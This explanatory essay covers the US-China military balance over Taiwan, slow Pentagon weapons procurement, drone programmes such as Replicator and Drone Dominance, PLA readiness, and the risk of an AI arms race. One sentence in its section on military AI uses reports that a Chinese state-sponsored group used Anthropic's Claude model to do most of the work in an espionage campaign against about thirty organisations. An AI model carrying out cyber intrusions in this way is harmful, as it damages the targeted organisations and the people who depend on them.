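# US military modernisation, the balance of power in Asia, and the prospect of an AI arms race with China

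## The military balance in Asia and what AI adds to it

The United States and China have the world's two most expensive armed forces. The most likely cause of a war between them is Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people that China claims. Since the 1990s China has built forces that could take the island and keep the United States from interfering. American officials have responded with a series of plans to adopt new technology faster, and artificial intelligence (AI) has been central to those plans for the past decade. There are disputes over whether the United States has modernised too slowly and let China gain, and over whether a rush to put AI into weapons and command posts would start an arms race that leaves both countries less safe.

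Both disputes concern the *military balance*, meaning what each side's forces could achieve against the other in a particular war. Counting weapons is not enough to assess it. *Target Taiwan* (Goldstein 2025), a paper for a think tank that favours military restraint, notes that China may now have more warships than the United States, while the US fleet still far exceeds China's in tonnage. Neither figure determines who would win in the Taiwan Strait, which is off China's coast and thousands of miles from most American forces.

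### Taiwan and the first island chain

The first island chain is the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and Borneo that encloses China's near seas. Japan and the Philippines are US treaty allies, so a Chinese warship heading for the open Pacific has to pass between islands from which American or allied forces could attack it. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the annual report to Congress by the Department of Defense (2025), described the chain as the current focus of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party. Taiwan lies in the middle of the chain. *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question*, a brief for an Indian think tank by Saxena (2026), argues that conquering the island would free the Chinese navy to move into the Indian Ocean.

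Chinese and Philippine crews already clash elsewhere along the chain. In June 2024 the China Coast Guard rammed and boarded Philippine boats carrying supplies to an outpost at Second Thomas Shoal. Taiwan is more dangerous because China has never renounced force there and will not compromise on the island's status. American law does not oblige the United States to defend Taiwan, but Washington arms it, and President Biden said several times that he would defend it, according to Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024).

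The Department of Defense thinks Beijing is probably weighing four options: pressure short of war, a campaign of missile and air strikes, a blockade, and an amphibious landing. A blockade or a landing would need many ships, which are vulnerable to aircraft. A speaker on The International Security Podcast concluded that China must therefore control the air first, because the war would go very badly for Chinese shipping if American fighters could operate freely from bases in East Asia.

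China has the advantage in both distance and airfields around Taiwan. According to Goldstein, Taiwan is 90 miles from the Chinese coast, 390 from Okinawa, more than 1,700 from Guam and more than 5,000 from Hawaii. *Concrete Sky*, Walton and Shugart's study of air bases for the Hudson Institute, counts 134 Chinese air bases within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, with more than 650 hardened aircraft shelters. The United States and its partners have about a third of China's military airfield capacity in that radius. Without South Korea and the Philippines, whose governments might refuse to let American aircraft fight from their soil, the share drops to 15 percent. Chinese missiles can also reach the remaining bases. Goldstein cites a 2015 RAND Corporation study which found that 36 missiles could close Kadena, the main US air base on Okinawa, to fighters for four days. The United States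 is building airstrips and ports on other Pacific islands, but Ely Ratner, a former Pentagon official for the region, told Axios for *Taiwan 2027* (2025) that most of the work was at an early stage and moving at a peacetime pace.

Analysts disagree about whether China would open a war by striking US air bases. Walton and Shugart worry that rows of unprotected aircraft invite a first strike. Goldstein expects Beijing to leave the bases alone at the start, since attacking them would bring the United States into a war Beijing hopes to keep it out of. Both could be right, because Goldstein's argument depends on Chinese leaders thinking the United States might stay out. If they were sure it would intervene, they would have reason to strike first.

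Geography is a problem for China too. Saxena judges that the PLA could already land troops on Taiwan's western beaches but could not supply several divisions across them. It would need a working port, and Taiwan has prepared to defend or wreck the four that matter (Taipei, Kaohsiung, Keelung and Taichung). A blockade would not require a landing and would hurt Taiwan badly, because the island imports 95 to 97 percent of its energy, but it would also give the United States time to bring forces across the Pacific.

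### The 2027 goal

In October 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee set the PLA a "centenary goal" for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of its founding. The public wording calls for faster "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", which roughly mean modern vehicles and weapons, the networks that link them, and AI. There are further goals for 2035 and 2049. When reporters asked what the 2027 goal meant, a defence ministry spokesman talked about theory, equipment, personnel and training. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* notes that Chinese writings do not explicitly tie the goal to a war over Taiwan, though some suggest that a stronger PLA could push Taiwan's leaders into negotiations.

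The explicit link between 2027 and Taiwan comes from American officials. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan was manifest "in the next six years". Saxena observes that he was also asking for a larger budget. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later traced the estimate to a speech in which Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the PLA to be able to seize Taiwan by 2027 rather than 2035. Neither government has published the speech. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready by 2027 but had not decided to invade in that year or any other. An American official told reporters that at a summit that November Xi had denied having plans for either 2027 or 2035.

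So the order, if the intelligence is right, concerns a capability. In December 2025 the Pentagon wrote that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Three months later US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification (Reuters, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). *U.S. Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) notes that the agencies also thought Chinese officials saw a high risk of failure. These judgements are compatible, because an army can train to be ready by a certain date without its government intending to invade then.

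By October 2026 US officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They said that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, and that an anti-corruption purge had left the Central Military Commission with two active members, including Xi, down from seven. They expected the danger to rise after the election if the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, won again. One official said an invasion would probably be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings.

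### How the PLA changed, and how Washington answered

In early 1991 a US-led coalition defeated Iraq's large army in about six weeks, using stealth aircraft, satellites and precision-guided bombs. Much of Iraq's equipment was Soviet or Chinese and resembled the PLA's own. China's leaders concluded that their force of massed infantry and old tanks was obsolete, and in 1993 they told the PLA to prepare for local wars under "high-technology conditions".

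In 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States, and over the following months China fired missiles into the sea near the island. In March 1996 President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The PLA had no good way to threaten them and spent the next two decades acquiring one. It bought Russian destroyers, submarines and fighters, learned to build its own, and fielded large numbers of accurate missiles, some of which can hit ships. American planners call these forces anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD, because they make it dangerous to enter a region or operate inside it. The DF-26 missile, with a range of 3,000 to 4,000 kilometres, can reach Guam.

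Xi then reorganised the PLA from 2015 onwards into regional commands that combine army, navy and air units. China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since his first full year as party leader. But the PLA lacks experience of war. It last fought on the Vietnamese border, in clashes that Saxena dates from 1979 to 1991, and in January 2026 the purge reached the last two serving officers of its high command who had seen combat there. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, takes its title from Chinese military writers' term for the habits of an army long at peace.

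For much of this period the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. Its focus shifted in November 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became known as the Third Offset. An offset is an attempt to make up for a rival's numbers with better technology. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army in the 1950s, and on stealth and precision weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. After it used stealth and precision weapons against Iraq's army in 1991, China set out to match them, and by 2014 Hagel was looking for the next advantage. His deputy, Robert Work, looked for it mainly in autonomous machines and in software that works alongside soldiers.

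The 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. The Biden administration kept that priority, calling China the "pacing challenge", and in 2023 launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of drones by August 2025. The main complaint about slow modernisation is that such plans have not produced weapons quickly enough.

### Deterrence, the security dilemma and arms races

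Washington aims to deter an attack on Taiwan. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. Taiwan's anti-ship missiles are an example, since they could sink the vessels that would resupply a landing force. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an attack by threatening harm after one. Goldstein mentions sanctions like those on Russia, and an American effort to cut China's seaborne trade through the Strait of Malacca. Unlike punishment, denial requires forces that can survive near Taiwan. But punishment deters only if Beijing believes that other countries would bear heavy economic losses after the island had already fallen.

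A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. In 2024 the United States deployed mid-range and anti-ship missile launchers to the Philippines. Washington and Manila saw these as tools of denial. Beijing objected, and the Department of Defense reports that Beijing sees a bipartisan American campaign to contain China. In the same document, the Department states that the United States does not seek "to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". Such assurances are hard to believe when launchers that can hit an invasion fleet may also be able to hit the Chinese coast.

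In an *arms race*, two rivals each expand or improve their forces in response to the other, faster than they otherwise would. Altman (2026), in *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, reported a speech of 5 December 2026 in which Admiral Sam Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, described a mandate "to meet and exceed" China's build-up, which fits the American side of that definition. Paparo also said that the United States could do very little to deter China's build-up, which, if true, suggests that the build-up is largely independent of what the United States does. The Pentagon's account is hard to reconcile with that, because it describes the PLA as measuring its concepts and weapons against the "strong enemy", the United States.

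*Escalation* is an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict. China escalated deliberately in August 2022, when it fired at least four ballistic missiles over Taiwan in response to a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Escalation is inadvertent when neither side intended it, and misreading the other side's actions is a common cause. Chinese activity in the Western Pacific rose sharply in October and November 2026 and caused alarm abroad. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, judges that several operations had probably overlapped and that there was no single coordinated exercise. A commander who mistook this activity for the start of an attack could have made preparations that led to war.

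### What militaries use AI for

*Intelligence analysis* is the oldest and most established of the four main uses. Satellites and drones collect far more images than people can look at, so software picks out the ships, vehicles or launchers that are worth an analyst's time. The Pentagon began Project Maven for this purpose in 2017 and now regularly uses its software.

A *decision-support system* gathers information, proposes targets or recommends actions to a human commander. Maven has become one, and in February 2024 US forces used it to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The PLA wants similar systems. Its core operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, depends on AI to sift data from every service and find weak points in the American force. The Pentagon describes Chinese work on AI-enabled warfare as still experimental and the doctrine as unfinished.

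An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A vehicle that only steers itself does not meet this definition. Limited versions of autonomous weapons have existed for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which defends US warships against incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone, which circles until it detects a radar and dives on it. Large groups of drones that divide up targets among themselves are mostly still in trials.

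In *cyber operations*, AI can search for flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, and such tools are already in use. The American company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies put AI among the top global threats and noted its use in combat, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

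In a conflict over Taiwan, AI would matter mainly by speeding up the *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The side that completes those steps faster can hit ships before they unload or launchers before they move. But the Department of Defense expects the PLA to struggle to check the results of its strikes in time to order new ones because its units coordinate poorly, a problem that better software may not fix. AI could also make US forces less dependent on runways. Walton and Shugart recommend missiles and some kinds of autonomous aircraft because these can fly from short or damaged runways, or without any, but they do not expect large numbers before the 2030s.

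### The lag and the race

A *modernisation lag* is the delay between a technology becoming available and a military fielding it in useful numbers, compared with a rival's delay. Assessing whether the United States suffers from one means examining Pentagon procurement, Chinese progress, and whether the difference has made war more likely. Whether an AI arms race would endanger both countries is a separate question, which concerns the effects of both rushing to field the technology. A person can think the Pentagon is far too slow and still fear a race, or think the lag is exaggerated and the race is well under way.

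If the US military is lagging, its efforts to catch up could feed an AI arms race with China. The Pentagon might buy targeting software and autonomous drones faster so that an invasion would fail. Chinese planners could not tell whether the software was only for sinking a landing fleet or would also be used to hunt the mobile launchers that carry part of China's nuclear deterrent. If they assumed the worst, they would speed up their own programmes, and both militaries would have a reason to cut short testing and human review. But if Washington held back for fear of this and Beijing did not, the US would become less able to stop an invasion in the place where war is most likely. Which danger is greater depends on whether the lag is real and whether AI would close it.

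## The case that slow US modernisation has weakened deterrence

Michèle Flournoy, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Obama, argued in Foreign Affairs' *How to Prevent a War in Asia* (2020) that the risk of war between the United States and China was higher than it had been for decades. She blamed China's growing strength and the erosion of American deterrence, and traced part of that erosion to the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, devoted a book to the buying problem in the same year, *The Kill Chain*. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024), a bipartisan panel that Congress created, came to similar conclusions, and so did the editorial board of The New York Times in December 2025. Put together, their argument has five steps:

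1. The Pentagon takes so long to buy weapons that many are out of date when they arrive.
2. China fields new weapons faster, and has chosen ones that threaten the bases, ships, satellites and networks on which US forces depend.
3. It therefore becomes doubtful that the United States could defeat an attack on Taiwan or another partner.
4. Chinese leaders notice, and may misjudge what US forces can do or whether Washington would fight.
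5. A war that neither government wanted becomes more likely.

The argument requires only that China's leaders believe that a quick attack would succeed, or that Washington would not think it worth reversing. They could believe either without being reckless, and even if China were not the stronger power overall.

### How a lag could lead to a war

Chinese doctrine calls for crippling an enemy's satellites and command networks at the start of a war, an approach PLA writers call "system destruction warfare". Flournoy concludes that the United States can no longer expect to win control of the air, sea or space quickly, and that uncertainty about the outcome could tempt Beijing to take risks. Chinese leaders might decide that the United States is declining and distracted, and attack or blockade Taiwan, believing that Washington would have to accept the result.

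A more limited Chinese move could also backfire. Flournoy writes that Chinese plans for taking Taiwan include early cyberattacks on the power grids around military bases in the United States, to keep American forces at home. The same grids supply hospitals and emergency services, so an attack would probably kill civilians and make Americans more determined to fight. Faster procurement would do little to prevent this misjudgment of how Americans would react.

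The United States could do more to change Beijing's estimate of whether an invasion would work. Flournoy suggests that if US forces could credibly threaten to sink every Chinese warship, submarine and merchant ship in the South China Sea within 72 hours, Chinese leaders would have to consider whether Taiwan was worth their entire fleet. She thinks the Pentagon could partly achieve this by using existing weapons differently, but that it spends too much on older types of ship, aircraft and vehicle and too little on drones, AI, long-range missiles and networks that keep working under attack.

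Her essay also gives non-military reasons for Chinese doubt, including the 2008 financial crisis, the American withdrawal from a Pacific trade agreement and the unfilled diplomatic posts of the first Trump administration. Even on her account, then, faster military modernisation would remove only some of Beijing's doubts.

Brose focuses more narrowly on technology. In a review with the same title as Brose's book, *The Kill Chain*, Hammes (2021) explains that Brose thinks the side with the faster and more effective kill chain will win a modern war. Brose describes an acquisition system "optimized for risk aversion and cost accounting", which drives away the companies with the best technology. Large technology firms spend $70 billion a year on innovation, compared with the Pentagon's $5 billion, and have little to gain from military work. Small firms cannot cope with the paperwork and slow payments.

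Brose would set aside 5 percent of the defence budget, almost $40 billion, for solving specific military problems, and let anyone compete for the money. He considers large numbers of autonomous weapons essential. Even with these changes and more forces stationed in Asia, he expects only parity with China, which he thinks would be enough to deter it. Hammes finds the analysis useful but objects that it neglects strategy, training and other factors that have decided past wars. He adds that Brose offers no way to change the incentives that lead Congress to support old weapons.

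The Commission thought the US ability to defeat an attack was in doubt. Its members found unanimously that China had "largely negated the U.S. military advantage in the Western Pacific" and that US forces could not be confident of winning. The New York Times relied on a classified Pentagon assessment, the "Overmatch brief". According to Taipei Times (2025), the brief described Chinese capabilities for destroying US forces and identified weak points in American supply chains. Slate's *This Newspaper Editorial Should Be Making Pentagon Leaders Sweat* (2025) dates the brief to 2021, although the Times editorial board wrote that top White House officials had received it within the past year.

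Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. Brose wrote in 2020 that the United States had lost "almost every single time" in a decade of war games against China. Hot Air's *Is the US Military Overmatched?* (2025) quotes Pete Hegseth telling a podcast in November 2024, shortly before he became defence secretary, "We lose every time". The two statements are so alike that Hegseth may have been repeating Brose's claim, in which case they should not count as separate confirmations. The editorial board conceded that "war games can be wrong". Analysts' published results are a better guide.

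The claim that China fields weapons faster has the least direct support. The Commission wrote that China was "outpacing" the United States "in many ways", but its evidence was the results of two decades of focused Chinese investment. A country can catch up by spending more, copying, or concentrating on one region, even if its weapons take as long to develop as American ones. A proper test would compare how long similar weapons take from start to delivery in both countries. The PLA does not publish those dates, while American delays are much easier to document.

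### Why the Pentagon buys slowly

A major weapon begins as a list of requirements, such as how far it must fly and how much it must carry. The Pentagon then fixes targets for cost, schedule and performance before engineers have done most of the design work. If the threat changes or a better component appears, the programme usually continues towards the original targets, because officials judge it against them. Even the simplest purchases can go through this process. *Fixing the Pentagon's gilded fortress* (2025), a New York Times editorial reprinted in the San Juan Daily Star, describes the Army's decision in 2011 to replace its pistols. The Army produced 350 pages of specifications, tested for years, and will not complete delivery until 2027 at the earliest.

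The budget process adds a further delay. The services start preparing a budget about two years before they can spend it, so an officer who sees a promising drone in autumn 2026 may have to wait until the budget year that begins in October 2028 to buy it. Congress has also passed the budget months late for much of the past 15 years. Until it does, the Pentagon runs on stopgap laws that generally hold spending at the previous year's level and forbid new programmes.

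Congress votes money for particular programmes, and the Pentagon needs its approval to move large sums between them. A manager who finds that a project no longer makes sense therefore has little reason to give up the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that, as a result, managers must secure long-term funding before they know what the forces need, then spend it quickly so that another programme does not get it. GAO gives the example of the Army's augmented-reality headsets. After three attempts over eight years, the Army had almost 10,000 that did not meet soldiers' needs, and most were going into storage.

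Flournoy and many others describe a "valley of death" between a working prototype and a production contract. A company can often win research money to build a few examples of a new drone. Building thousands requires purchasing money from a separate budget line, which a service must have requested in advance, and a start-up may run out of cash while it waits. Prototypes can cross this gap. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to buy from commercial technology firms, had produced more than 80 prototypes when the Commission reported, and 52 had led to products that reached the forces. But the Commission complained that the dozens of such offices have trouble getting their products made in large numbers.

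Old weapons, by contrast, have supporters in Congress and the services. Every production line employs people in some member of Congress's district. The editorial board, citing the watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, counted more than $52 billion that Congress had added unasked to the proposed 2026 defence budget. The additions included $240 million for the Gray Eagle, a drone the Army had labelled obsolete. Within the services, pilots and ship captains hold most of the senior posts, and a 2020 RAND study found that leaders tended to promote officers with backgrounds similar to their own. By one count the board cited, more than 80 percent of the four-star officers who retired between 2018 and 2023 took jobs in the defence industry.

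Some of this caution has a purpose. Testing catches weapons that do not work, and Congress controls spending by programme because voters expect it to know where the money goes. The Commission believed these habits suited a period when the United States had no military equal and could safely wait.

### Twelve years to a first capability

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, examined 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes. The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion developing and buying them, not counting classified programmes or the cost of running the weapons afterwards. The average expected time to deliver a capability had risen to just over 12 years. That covers the time from the start of a programme until some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it; delivering the full number takes longer.

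The headline average appears to describe weapons that have not arrived yet. Among the major programmes, the 43 that had already reached this first capability took 132 months, or 11 years, on average. Another 17 had not reached it, and their managers expected to need an average of 149 months, which GAO suspects is too optimistic. The average excludes six programmes that had no current delivery date. Eight others had postponed tests or production decisions without changing their delivery dates.

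The Pentagon has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which is meant to produce a prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, meaning that nobody had shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Most of those still on the route were not ready for use. The Army took seven years to identify which technologies its new infantry vehicle, the XM30, depended on, and then found that several were immature. The F-15EX fighter, which started with proven technology, went into full production within five years.

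GAO recommended that rapid programmes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. This should help the programmes meet their schedules, but it may not get new weapons to the forces any sooner, because the early development would still be needed and the programmes would be timed from a later start.

The Navy tried to save time in another way with the Constellation frigate, a new class of small warship that it decided in 2020 to base on ready-made European designs. The New York Times, as reported by Slate, blamed big contractors and their allies in Congress and the bureaucracy for taking over and falling back into old habits. GAO had warned in 2024 that the unstable design was stalling construction, and had advised the Navy to consider finishing the design before starting on a second ship. In November 2025, after more than five years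 of development, the Navy secretary cut the order from 20 ships to two. By March 2026 the Navy had told the builder to stop ordering material while it reviewed those two as well, and planned to use $2 billion to find the shipyard other work and keep its workers.

The Navy is also behind schedule on ships it already knows how to build. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*, citing the GAO assessment, reports that the first 13 follow-on ships of the newest version of the Arleigh Burke destroyer were 55 months behind schedule, up from 41 months a year earlier. One cause was frequent design changes. The others were late supplies and difficulty hiring workers at current wages, which faster contracting would not have fixed.

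### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator to prove that the Pentagon could buy weapons differently. The plan was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers. The Defense Innovation Unit ran the project, bypassing the services' normal planning and purchasing. The Washington Times (2024) put Replicator's funding at about $500 million in the 2024 budget year. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), a second batch of air and sea drones followed later in 2024, along with software to make them more autonomous.

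In July 2024, a year before Replicator's deadline, the Commission praised the program for demonstrating that rapid procurement was possible. That praise proved generous. The exact number of systems delivered is classified, but current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the forces had received only hundreds by August 2025. Responsible Statecraft notes that the Congressional Research Service also put the number in the hundreds.

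Officials were more positive. Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that the project had made "enormous strides". The headline of Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, quotes T. S. Allen, a former director of the project. He counted hundreds of drones delivered, and MeriTalk reports that thousands more were on contract. Those contracts are useful, but commanders cannot use the drones to sink landing ships until they are delivered.

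The Washington Times (2025) describes another defence, that Replicator's more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys such weapons. This may be partly right, since later drone programmes also bypassed the services. But Hicks had set a number and a date, and the project missed both. WJBC, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, lists software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays among the reasons. Replicator had a senior patron and exemptions from the usual process, so its shortfall suggests that bureaucracy is only part of the problem; American companies were also not ready to build what the Pentagon wanted.

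In November 2025 the Pentagon said it had moved all of Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command. Breaking Defense's *‘It's alive’* (2025) reported the following month that the group was running war games and working on larger attack drones with longer range. Such drones suit the distances in the Pacific, but developing them means starting again on machines that are harder to build.

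### Drone Dominance and the reforms of November 2025

The Pentagon's other main effort, the Drone Dominance programme, buys small, cheap drones. The Pentagon sets a task instead of writing a long specification, and military crews try out companies' drones in a series of competitions called Gauntlets. The best performers receive orders. Many of the drones are "first-person view" models, which a pilot steers through a video feed, so they are not necessarily autonomous weapons.

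The first Gauntlet ended in March 2026 with eleven companies on the leaderboard. By mid-June the programme had received its first order, and qualifying trials for the next round were finishing at Camp Grayling in Michigan. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) counted 49 companies at the trials with 79 systems, which had to carry out long-range strikes and close-quarters attacks. In September the Pentagon named the winners and said it would buy about 60,000 drones from them, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The two top scorers, Neros and Perennial Autonomy, are not traditional large contractors.

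This was very quick by Pentagon standards, but Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found in August that the first-round companies could not get enough parts to deliver on time. As with Replicator, faster contracting exposed the limits of manufacturing capacity.

Hegseth has meanwhile tried to change the system as a whole. In November 2025 he issued orders to rename and rebuild it as the "Warfighting Acquisition System", and the Pentagon published an Acquisition Transformation Strategy. The main changes answer the complaints of Flournoy, Brose and the Commission fairly directly:

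- Managers are to run portfolios of related weapons, where they previously ran single programmes. They should find it easier to drop a failing project in favour of a better one.
- Programmes are to use open technical standards wherever practicable, so that the Pentagon can replace a sensor or a piece of software without redesigning the whole weapon.
- The strategy looks for a new route that could assemble complete kill chains from commercial products within 24 months.
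- A separate order overhauls the process by which the services agree on requirements.

Congress wrote some of the same ideas into the defence authorisation act for 2026, including a preference for commercial products. It is too early to judge the results. Much of the schedule data in GAO's July 2026 assessment dates from 2025, so the 12-year average is weak evidence about reforms that began that November. GAO has seen earlier reforms fail when they were carried out, and it reports that most programmes are short of acquisition staff and are not replacing people who leave. Hegseth also halved the staff of the Pentagon's testing office in May 2025 but left many of the testing requirements in place, and the New York Times board worried that this could lengthen the queue.

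Drones have received most of the attention since then. In July 2026 Hegseth put a single official, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership, in charge of uncrewed systems and defences against them. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) describes this as the latest step in his campaign to field weapons faster. At the end of September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later he asked for $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems, a hundred times what Replicator received in the 2024 budget year (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). He wants Congress to provide the money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple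 majority in the Senate.

### Whether the average applies to drones and software

GAO's 12-year average describes major programmes such as submarines, bombers and satellites, so it is a poor guide to how long it takes to field the drones and software that Flournoy and Brose want. A programme normally counts as "major" only if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on developing it or more than $4.5 billion on buying it. If the 60,000 drones from the second Gauntlet cost $5,000 each, the whole purchase would come to $300 million, far below the threshold for purchases.

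But the same system has sometimes been just as slow with software and uncrewed machines. OCX, the Air Force's new software-heavy ground control system for GPS satellites, had been in development for more than 13 years and had cost over $7 billion when the service's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that a failure to act on users' feedback was leaving a growing list of problems unresolved.

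Reformers say the Navy needs weapons like Orca, a very large uncrewed submarine, in the Pacific. The Navy began the programme in 2017 and received the first prototype in September 2025. At the time of GAO's 2026 assessment, the Navy expected the other four in January 2027, more than a year later than GAO had reported the year before. If that date holds, the Navy will have taken about ten years to get five prototypes.

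Drone Dominance shows that the Pentagon can now order small drones within months. These drones would be among the most important weapons at the start of a war over Taiwan only if they were already on the island or on ships nearby. Weapons that could reach the strait from Okinawa or Guam are larger and more complex, and some will cost enough to exceed GAO's threshold. The slow record of the big programmes is still relevant to these weapons.

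## The case that China's advantage is overstated or has other causes

The argument that slow procurement has weakened deterrence assumes that China's new weapons would work in a war, and that the United States lost ground because it bought its own too slowly. Critics dispute both. Some think the PLA would fight much worse than its equipment suggests. Others think even a competent Chinese force would find it very hard to conquer anything across water. Other analysts agree that the balance has shifted but blame American wars in the Middle East, or think China was bound to catch up near its own coast once it became rich.

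### How well the PLA would fight

Jones and colleagues based their November 2026 study of the PLA's readiness for battle on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with Chinese forces, and on written sources, including translated Chinese documents. They agree that China has improved "almost across the board" and poses a serious threat inside the first island chain, but they question how well the PLA could use its equipment under fire.

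A PLA unit has two leaders, a military commander and a political commissar. Jones and colleagues see a risk that the two would disagree in combat or react too slowly. Heath (2025), in the RAND Corporation paper *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, describes the commissar as the commander's equal, who has a veto but is trained mainly in politics and ideology. A party committee in each unit also oversees all important decisions. Commanders have asked their committees whether a malfunctioning submarine should surface and whether a ship should rescue stranded fishermen.

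The PLA also has trouble hitting moving targets, because they may be gone before it completes the kill chain. Observers told the researchers that the Chinese air force is far better at hitting stationary ones, according to *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026). This weakness would help ships at sea and truck-mounted missile launchers, both of which could attack an invasion fleet, but it would not protect the runways at Kadena.

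China's most important weakness in a landing on Taiwan may be anti-submarine warfare, because American submarines could sink transport ships without first winning control of the air. Jones and colleagues call it an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy, which has been slow to develop modern ways of finding submarines. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, is more cautious about the American advantage. Its chairman, Randy Schriver, says in Demarest (2026), *China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage*, that the United States still has an edge underwater but its decisive advantage is eroding. Chinese submarines are getting quieter, and the commission thinks China's most immediate undersea aim is to find American ones, so China could close much of the gap even if it is poor at this today.

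China has few overseas bases and limited capacity to move forces by air and sea, but these weaknesses matter less for Taiwan because they would hamper it mainly beyond the first island chain. Poor coordination between the services would hurt it anywhere. Jones and colleagues expect the joint commands Xi created to help, but think officers' habits will take longer to change. Training does not do enough to change them, since many exercises follow a script. One Chinese scholar complained of an insufficient "smell of gunpowder", and Ma describes a culture in which a single mistake can end a career.

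Corruption makes all of this worse. Jones and colleagues say it can lead to defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records. Xi has responded with purges. In July 2023 he replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear and conventional missiles. Island Defense, an anonymous website and so a weak source, reports that over the following months the authorities removed, investigated or expelled from the party at least nine more Rocket Force generals, and that the PLA's procurement department also lost several senior officials. By 2026 the purge had emptied most of the seats on the Central Military Commission. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, notes that the official explanations for the purge include not only corruption but also damage to the PLA's ability to fight and threats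 to the party's absolute control over it.

The purges could make the PLA more effective if they remove officers who faked records or bought bad equipment. But Jones and colleagues cannot tell whether the replacements are good commanders or merely loyal. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear also have a strong reason to wait for orders, a habit the reforms were supposed to break.

There are reasons to discount some of this evidence. The operators saw the PLA in peacetime, when it may conceal its capabilities, and they come from countries that might have to fight it. Jones and colleagues also set out to balance a literature that they think dwells on Chinese strengths, so they were looking for weaknesses. And the PLA would only need to fight better than its opponents, not well in absolute terms. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that every military, including the American one, would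 face serious difficulties in a war between major powers. US forces have not fought such a war recently either, and many of their ships and aircraft are decades old.

### An army built to keep the party in power

Heath goes further than Jones and colleagues, arguing that the PLA is not really preparing for a major war. He notes that China's leaders say the risk of such a war is low, yet they increased the official defence budget about tenfold between 2003 and 2024 and then complained that the PLA still could not carry out its missions. He explains this by arguing that modernisation serves mainly to keep the Communist Party in power. Aircraft carriers and stealth jets encourage national pride, the navy protects trade, and soldiers rescue people after earthquakes. None of this requires a force that could defeat the United States.

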